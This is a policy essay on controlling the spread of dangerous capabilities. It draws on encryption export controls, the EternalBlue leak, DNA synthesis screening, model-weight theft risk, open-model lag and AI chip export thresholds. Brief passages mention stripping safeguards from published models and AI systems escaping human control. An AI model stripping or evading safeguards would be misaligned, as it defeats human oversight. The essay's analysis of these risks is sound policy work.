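The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed the controls in steps. In 1996 the government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to add "key recovery" within two years. Under key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Companies and privacy groups disliked the idea, and in 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products.

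In January 2000 the United States dropped most of its remaining controls on encryption exports. *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. Anyone could publish open source encryption code online after sending the bureau a copy or the web address.

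The main practical argument for this retreat was that foreigners no longer needed American products. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) cites a 1999 count by researchers at George Washington University, who found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms were losing sales to foreign competitors that sold strong encryption.

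The controls may still have achieved their original aim. Most software in the 1990s shipped with weak encryption or none, and American intelligence probably read much traffic it would otherwise have missed. Only people with access to classified records could judge how valuable that was. But the policy also left weak encryption in software worldwide, including in the United States.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

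When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s engineers added export-grade methods to the standard so that American software could comply with export rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that many operators continued to support these methods after the rules had gone, to stay compatible with old software. Modern browsers never requested them, so leaving them switched on seemed harmless.

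In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's Wi-Fi network, could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server answered with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter everything that passed between the two computers. To save time, most servers generated one such key and reused it until the next restart, so an attacker needed to break it only once. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to break the key of a website belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications.

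A second flaw, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It affected a different method of agreeing on keys, and the fault was in the standard itself, so every modern browser was vulnerable. An attacker first had to do a long calculation for the prime number that a server used, which took the researchers a week. After that, breaking each connection that used the same prime took about 70 seconds. Two primes, which came with popular server software, accounted for 92% of the popular sites that still offered this export-grade method.

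The FREAK figures below come from scans that Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) ran on 3 March 2015, and the Logjam figures come from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015).

| Servers at risk | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | not given |
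| Mail servers, depending on the protocol | not given | 8.4% to 14.8% |

These are shares of exposed servers, not of victims, and a FREAK attack also needed a vulnerable browser. Many operators soon fixed the problem, and the share of trusted servers exposed to FREAK dropped from 36.7% to 6.5%. One of the researchers told Threatpost (2016) that they had not expected to find the old methods still in use.

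The US government meant to weaken encryption only for foreigners, but fifteen years after it abandoned the policy, American banks, universities and government sites were among those that still had the weakness. A control built into a product is likely to outlive the policy behind it. This matters for proposed AI chips that can be shut down remotely, because an attacker who learned to trigger the shutdown could use it against the chips' lawful owners.

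### EternalBlue and the patch that came first

By all public accounts, EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a mistake in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an operator take over another computer without a password or any action by the user. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, and that some officials worried about the danger of keeping such a serious flaw secret. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw, the agency would have lost a very productive source of intelligence.

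In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. It is still not publicly known how the group got them. American courts later convicted an NSA employee and a contractor who had each taken large amounts of secret material home, but prosecutors accused neither of supplying the Shadow Brokers. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools in March 2016, months before the first publication. Symantec thought the group might have captured them when the NSA used them in an attack. If so, even perfect security at the agency would not have kept the tools from spreading, because every use of a tool gives the target a chance to copy it.

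The NSA did eventually warn Microsoft, reportedly after it learned of the theft. What happened next took about three and a half months:

- On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a free update that removed the flaw from the versions of Windows it still supported.
- On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May, 59 days after the update, somebody released WannaCry.
- On 27 June, 105 days after the update, NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine.

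WannaCry scrambled the files on a computer, demanded $300 or more in Bitcoin, and used EternalBlue to spread to other computers by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It would have reached more if Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, hadn't registered a web address he found in its code. The program stopped if that address existed. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

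In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Every infected organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. The service's own IT body had warned trusts in March and April to install the update. Unpatched computers were a bigger problem than old ones. Kaspersky, another security company, found that about 98% of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which the update was freely available.

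NotPetya did more damage. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a network, it spread with EternalBlue and another leaked NSA tool, and it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines. Those passwords let it enter computers that had the Microsoft update, so a single computer without the update could bring down a network where every other machine had it. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck reported $870 million in damage, and the White House estimated the total at about $10 billion. Western governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. An American grand jury indicted six of its officers in 2020, but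 no court has tried them, and Russia denies the accusation.

The NSA's loss of the tool made both attacks possible in the form they took. Thousands of organisations then made them much worse by not installing a free update for two or three months. Some had reason to wait, because an update can break the software that runs a hospital scanner or a factory, and testing takes time. But plans for dealing with a leaked capability can't assume that everyone will install the fix promptly.

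### DNA made to order

The genetic sequences of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus have been public for years, and nobody can withdraw them. A sequence is harmless by itself. To use it, a laboratory needs the DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. The customer sends the sequence, and the company builds the DNA chemically and ships it. The company learns who the customer is and what they want before making any DNA, so gene synthesis can be controlled at that point even though the sequences are public.

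Expert virologists have shown that the danger is real. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered for about $100,000. The team had long experience with this family of viruses, and a beginner would have found the work much harder, so screening DNA orders is one barrier among several.

Gene synthesis companies that screen orders confirm that the customer exists and belongs to a suitable institution, and they use software to compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A trained employee examines any match. Many matches are false alarms, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. If doubts remain, the company asks about the purpose of the work and the customer's permits. It can then ship the order, refuse it or alert the authorities, and it keeps a record.

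Much of the industry screens orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which leading companies formed in 2009, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but there is no complete register of suppliers to check this against. The remaining fifth is outside the agreement, although some of those companies may screen as well. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can offer lower prices. This is one reason several companies that screen have asked governments to make it compulsory.

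Governments have been slow to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders. The United States has published voluntary guidance since 2010. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. The framework also covered the makers of benchtop machines, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. In May 2025, just as the requirement was coming into force, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and at the start of 2026 there was still no replacement and no federal law requiring companies in general to screen. Early in 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules.

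Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory throughout the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states agree. At the start of 2026, more than fifteen years after the industry agreed on a method, the main Western governments still relied largely on companies to screen voluntarily.

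Gene synthesis resembles a model that a company runs on its own servers more than it resembles weights that anyone can download. A company that synthesizes genes or hosts a model can check its customers and refuse requests, whereas the developer of a downloadable model never sees what people ask it.

### Where model weights fit

The table compares the three cases with the weights of a frontier model that its developer has not published.

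| | Cost of a copy | Who holds it | Recall | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Anyone, and many foreign firms could write their own | Impossible | Not needed for strong encryption; server operators could switch off export-grade methods |
| EternalBlue | Almost nothing | One agency at first, everyone after April 2017 | Impossible | One free update |
| DNA of a dangerous virus | Nothing for a public sequence; money and expert work for a virus | Anyone has the sequence, few have the virus | Impossible for the sequence | Vaccines for some viruses, after months or years of work for others |
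| Unpublished frontier weights | A portable drive and a few hours | The developer and the data centres that run the model | Impossible once a copy is out | None for the model itself |

Model weights are larger than the other digital items but only slightly harder to copy. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. That gives an alert security team time to notice the transfer, which it would hardly have had with a program as small as EternalBlue.

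Controls on frontier AI have far fewer holders to cover than controls on encryption did. One person wrote PGP, and any competent cryptographer could have written something similar, so export controls on encryption had to cover hundreds of independent suppliers. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. People who cite the encryption wars as proof that governments can't control software tend to overlook this difference. With so few holders, guarding the weights is worth attempting, at least until training becomes cheap enough for many others to build such models.

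The worst feature of stolen weights is that no patch can disable them. EternalBlue depended on a single mistake in Windows, which Microsoft could fix with one update. A stolen model with strong hacking skills could search any program for mistakes, and software makers would have to find and fix them one at a time. Defenders with access to an equally good model could do much of that work in advance, if they get it early enough. But hospitals and shipping companies would still have to install every fix, and in 2017 many of them had not installed the update that blocked EternalBlue.

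## Estimating how long a control can hold and what one lapse costs

Defenders can get ahead of a dangerous model only while few people have it. Two simple calculations and some recent measurements give a rough idea of how long that period lasts and how much of it a single lapse wastes. (A lapse is any failure of care that lets a controlled item or capability through, whether an engineer, an exporter or a rule-maker commits it.)

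### The argument from diligence

People who want much stricter security around frontier models usually rely on four premises:

- Nobody can recall a copy.
- The least careful holder sets the level of protection for everyone, because a thief needs only one copy.
- The number of holders grows over time.
- Each lapse shortens the time that everyone else has to prepare.

If all four are true, carelessness does permanent damage, and most of it falls on people other than the careless party.

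Barnett gives the most complete version of this argument. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. He thinks governments could reverse four others, including weak enforcement. The developments also make one another worse. For example, if a government has lost track of many chips, cheaper training becomes more dangerous because somebody can train on the missing chips. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return, so he wants governments to act early. His classification rests on judgement, though, and he offers no measurements to support it.

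The first two premises are much stronger for weights than for chips, because chips wear out and usually leak one batch at a time. The last two premises depend on numbers.

### Five holders, two years

Suppose n developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has a probability p of losing it in any given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nothing leaks in t years is:

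(1 − p)^(nt)

For five holders over two years, the exponent is 10. The chance of no leak is about 60% if p is 5%, and about 90% if p is 1%. With ten holders and p at 5%, the chance of no leak over the same two years drops to 36%. Five holders reach an even chance of a leak after 2.7 years if p is 5%, and after almost 14 years if p is 1%. Nobody knows the value of p, partly because a company may never notice a theft.

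The formula also shows how much one careless company matters. If four companies have a yearly risk of 1% and the fifth has 20%, the chance of two years without a leak is 59%, about the same as if all five had a risk of 5%. Reducing the four careful companies' risk to zero would raise that chance only to 64%, while reducing the fifth's to 1% would raise it to 90%.

Leaks at different companies are probably not independent, and assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. AI companies use much of the same software, hardware and cloud services, so one undiscovered flaw could expose several of them at once. For a given p, this clusters the leaks, which raises the chance that nothing leaks at all. If the five companies always leaked together, the chance of two years without a leak at p = 5% would be 90% instead of 60%.

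On the other hand, a thief who finds one company too well guarded will try another, so better security at four companies can increase the risk at the fifth. A stolen model that is good at hacking could help the thief break into other companies. p probably also rises as models become more valuable to steal.

A stolen model can also stay secret. An intelligence service that stole the weights would most likely keep them to itself, but it would become a sixth holder that could lose them. The NSA kept its EternalBlue exploit secret for years before it leaked.

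### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

The second calculation concerns people who train their own model. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $10 million after

ln(100) / ln(g) years.

That is about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and just over a year if g is 60, the top of the range Barnett collected.

Published estimates of g mostly concern algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a growth factor of about 3 a year for algorithms and about 1.3 a year for the computing a dollar buys. Their product, 3.9, shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4.

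*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and also estimates about 3.5. It starts from the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, estimates how much of that growth came from additional compute, and attributes the rest to algorithms. One of its main inputs comes from only two families of models, so its close agreement with other estimates may be partly luck. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common scale and found faster algorithmic progress than earlier work had, though they consider the results broadly consistent. The value of 6 represents these higher estimates.

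Using a single g for everyone is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017–2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer and learned to balance model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so someone with a small budget gains less from them than a frontier company does and may wait longer than the formula suggests.

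### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why falling costs need not erase the leaders' advantage. In their model, better hardware provides more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Together, these improvements have an "access effect", which lets more people afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more performance for the same money.

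They illustrate this with three kinds of actor: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. But by the time the individual can do so, the large investor has much stronger models.

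The early evidence fits the access effect well. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of 3.8 a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

If the model is right, regulators who watch the few largest investors will see new dangers first. The model also implies a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread, when the leaders can use their better models to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do.

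Pilz and colleagues note two exceptions. First, some tasks have a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model no longer gives the leader much of an advantage. Similarly, if a modest model can break into nearly all ordinary office networks, the defenders' better model may not help much. Second, some dangerous models need little compute. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

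The basic model also assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. The paper later drops that assumption, because developers publish weights and spies steal them.

### The measured lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measured this with an index that uses the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The scale gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

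score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, Ho and colleagues could compare models that never took the same test.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured the best open-weight model's lag as the time since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. This test favors open models, because the open model needs only a 5% chance of being ahead. If its estimated capability must be higher than any closed model's at that date, the average lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

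The true gap is probably larger, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests and leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks, measuring how long after a closed model first passed each score an open one did. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. By this measure, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

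The gap measured on private benchmarks may be too large, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes degrade a model's performance without anyone noticing. The public gets a given general capability roughly four to ten months after the frontier companies release it, though the lag can differ for individual skills, including hacking.

China, as a rival state, has a similar lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months after 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

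All these measurements show how long open models took to match a level that closed models had already reached. Nobody can yet measure how long today's closed models will keep their lead, which is what a government planning a defence would want to know.

### Why followers are months behind and not years

The second calculation gave 2.6 to 4.2 years, but the measured lag is four to ten months, mainly because the companies releasing open models do not have fixed budgets of $10 million. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold disadvantage is large, but much easier to overcome than a hundredfold one.

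Followers also increase their spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A follower who keeps pace with that trend gains from more compute as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could also reduce the compute followers need several-fold.

The table adds these advantages one at a time. It takes "several-fold" to mean threefold.

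| The follower | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| has a hundredth of the leader's budget and never increases it | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| has a tenth of the leader's budget and never increases it | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| has a tenth, and increases its compute 4.1 times a year | 11 months | 9 months |
| does all that and also trains on the leader's answers | 6 months | 4 to 5 months |

The last row is close to the measured lag, but this is weak confirmation because the result depends on how much training on answers is assumed to save. The six months would become almost eight if that training saved a factor of two instead of three, and about two and a half if it saved a factor of six.

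Followers also learn from publications and from researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI doubts that such copying favours followers very much, because leaders can read their rivals' papers and hire their staff too. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

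A criminal group with $10 million would wait years if it had to train its own model. It waits only months because a much richer company trains one and publishes the weights. Most of the delay that controls could in principle impose on criminals therefore depends on a few well-funded followers. These companies publish on purpose, so they aren't being careless by their own standards. Many of them are in China.

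### The price of one lapse

If a capability leaks publicly, defenders lose the time that remained before it would have become public anyway. If the lag is four months and the leak happens after one, they lose three months.

Combining this with the first calculation gives an average loss. The table is for five holders and counts only leaks that make the model available to everyone.

| Lag without a leak | Average loss if p = 5% | Average loss if p = 1% |
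|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 days | 1 day |
| 10 months | 1 month | 6 days |
| 4.2 years | 1.6 years | 5 months |

The loss grows roughly with the square of the lag while the lag is short, because a longer lag gives a leak more time to happen and increases the loss from each leak. The outcomes are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. With a four-month lag and a 5% risk, there is a 92% chance of losing nothing and an 8% chance of losing about two months.

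The fourth premise of the argument from diligence is therefore true but often matters little. If someone else will publish an equally capable model within four months, better security at the leading companies delays the spread of that capability only briefly. Better security becomes far more valuable if the followers also hold back or fall further behind. It is also more valuable for a model that a company has decided not to release, because the capability then exists for longer before anyone else can match it.

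The calculation leaves out two effects of theft. A rival state can use a stolen model as a starting point for its own research, and a stolen training method makes every later model cheaper. The four-month lag is also partly the result of earlier lapses, such as smuggled chips. Each lapse may have shortened the lag by only a few weeks, but it would be longer if a country or company had prevented most of them.

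### Preparing for the spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that the only remedy is to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

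Toner starts by distinguishing controls on the frontier from controls on a fixed capability. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as limiting who can build the world's largest computing clusters, can work for a long time because the frontier always needs enormous resources. Controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, gets harder every year because the resources it requires keep shrinking. If the amount of uranium needed for a weapon kept shrinking in the same way, Toner writes, inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

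Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals and power companies can rework their security, software makers can build the newest models into defensive products, and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

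In Toner's account, the buffer begins when experts can clearly forecast the danger, which can be before the capability exists. A government can therefore lengthen it by forecasting better as well as by delaying the spread. If the capability spreads four months after the first dangerous model appears, a warning six months before that model would give defenders ten months. Toner also supports limited, targeted delay, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

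Toner does not promise that this will work. Several new threats could arrive together, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because people have little experience of adapting to that.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, go further and argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They made the case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. One breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with no other protection. Resilience consists of many separate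 defences, which also help against attacks that don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think non-proliferation tends to escalate. Chip controls alone don't stop people from using open models and commercial services, so a government serious about denying a capability would have to license models, restrict publication and perhaps limit where researchers may work. They want anyone who proposes such controls to state in advance where they would stop. They judge an intervention more severely if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

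Their main evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find mistakes, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems under test, and fuzzers became a standard defensive tool. The two authors admit that some earlier changes were painful and that teenagers once brought down major websites. They also accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare, but consider early-access schemes such as Project Glasswing insufficient on their own.

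### Where defence is slow

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner observes that when she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and she would accept some delay herself. *Superintelligence Strategy* does propose durable controls on access, but Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote it, also worked on Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. That essay predicts that bad actors will strip the safeguards from published models. It urges governments to develop countermeasures early, using frontier models and, where necessary, classified data, and it includes planning for a world in which open models are unrestricted.

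Disagreement remains over harms that are slow to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is most convincing for software, where one company can fix a flaw for all its customers, and less so for biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, yet the first British authorisation came almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That is longer than any current estimate of the open-weight lag. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those steps now, for example by screening DNA orders. But governments have been slow to make that screening compulsory.

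Computer defences can be slow as well. WannaCry showed how slowly hospitals install even a free update, and some equipment takes years to replace. The comparison with fuzzers is also limited, because a person still has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, while the OpenAI models that AISI tested in 2026 carried out a complete break-in by themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They say the US government is not good at any of this and want it to improve. Supporters of non-proliferation can fairly answer that if governments will be slow for the next few years, a few extra months are worth having. Critics can fairly reply that a government too disorganised to make hospitals update their computers may also fail to keep track of chips.

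The remaining exception is a model that can do AI research. Barnett counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it is harmless in itself, because whoever runs it may be able to produce a dangerous successor. Preparation offers little protection if nobody knows what the successor will be able to do. This is a much better argument for long-lasting controls than the danger of ordinary hackers, but it depends on how far AI research becomes automated.

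### When delay is worth its price

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the exposed window, meaning the time between when attackers get a capability and when an adequate defence is in place. A delay is useful to the extent that it shortens this window, but each month of delay also brings lost research, lost business and spending on enforcement.

Suppose a country's hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable computers, but a model that can break into them will be public in 4 months, leaving them exposed for 8. If the expected damage is $500 million a month and delaying the release costs $100 million a month, an 8-month delay avoids $4 billion in expected damage and costs $800 million, a net benefit of $3.2 billion. A ninth month would cost another $100 million and prevent no further damage, because the hospitals would already have replaced the computers.

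The estimate needs four inputs:

1. **The date without the control.** It should take account of every route, since a barrier against theft buys no time if an equivalent model will be public next month.
2. **The date when the defence will be ready.** Somebody must have the money and the responsibility for it. If the hospitals don't start work until the model is released, the delay moves the exposed window without shortening it.
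3. **The expected damage per exposed month.** For a pandemic this could be so large that even a small probability justifies a high price.
4. **The cost of the delay per month.** It should include what defenders lose if they can't use the model either.

The hard case is a harm with no adequate defence in sight, because the period of exposure then has no foreseeable end. Delay is still worthwhile as long as the damage it prevents each month outweighs the burden of the control. But that monthly burden will grow as training gets cheaper, because the control will have to cover smaller and far more numerous sites, many of them belonging to universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

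## Setting the rules on who may make and buy AI chips

Governments that want to delay the spread of advanced AI usually start with chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market but own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

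Foundries have few suppliers too. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on the newest chips. Chinese chip designers still depend on Western design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Most foreign companies in this chain use American technology, so Washington can apply its export controls to their products through the foreign direct product rule.

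### How a chip threshold works

BIS has to define which chips need a licence, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying by the length makes the results comparable. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS doesn't count that speed.

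In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to sell China any chip that reached two thresholds. One was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and the other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because thousands of chips have to share results during training. Nvidia's A100, its best chip until the H100, met both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

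Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 by slowing the link on the H100. The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing power, but it was legal because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both processing power and link speed. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers worked around the slower link.

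BIS (2025) later explained that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the link speed and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without a density limit, a designer could get round the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia split an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule put the strictest controls on data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and on those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting some weaker data-centre chips to China.

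Nvidia then designed three more chips for China. The figures below follow from their published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400, density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

None of this was illegal. When a new product scores 1% or 2% below a limit, the company has probably designed it to fit, and officials should ask what the limit fails to measure. The H20's processor is much weaker than the H100's, but its memory, which the limit did not measure, is about a fifth faster. When a chip runs a finished model, it often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating, so the H20 is much better at that job than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. By August the government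 had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

A fixed limit at least lets exporters know in advance what they may sell. The House Select Committee on the CCP prefers a moving limit and supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie it to the chips China can make for itself in quantity. This resembles the test that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed for supercomputers in 1995, and it would be similarly hard to apply, because officials would need a reliable estimate of Chinese production.

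### The worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including several in the Middle East, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. Buyers in most of Southeast Asia still needed no licence. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to close such gaps with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

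The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips fairly freely for use in those countries. China and the other restricted countries would have got almost nothing. Most countries were in between and would have had allowances measured in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A single buyer there could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Each country's general allowance would have been 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though data-centre operators that passed a security review could have got more.

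Chip companies and several friendly governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came eighteen months later. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes how data-centre capacity spread in the meantime in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

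The rule might have made a difference to one reported project. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company called Aolani to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Each B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so the project would total about 1.3 billion TPP, well over Malaysia's three-year general allowance. However, some of the region's growth began before May 2025, and many of its data centres serve customers with no ties to China.

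The administration had defensible reasons for dropping the rule. Strict quotas for friendly countries could have pushed those countries towards Chinese suppliers once China had chips to spare. But the administration made a mistake by dropping the rule long before it had written a replacement.

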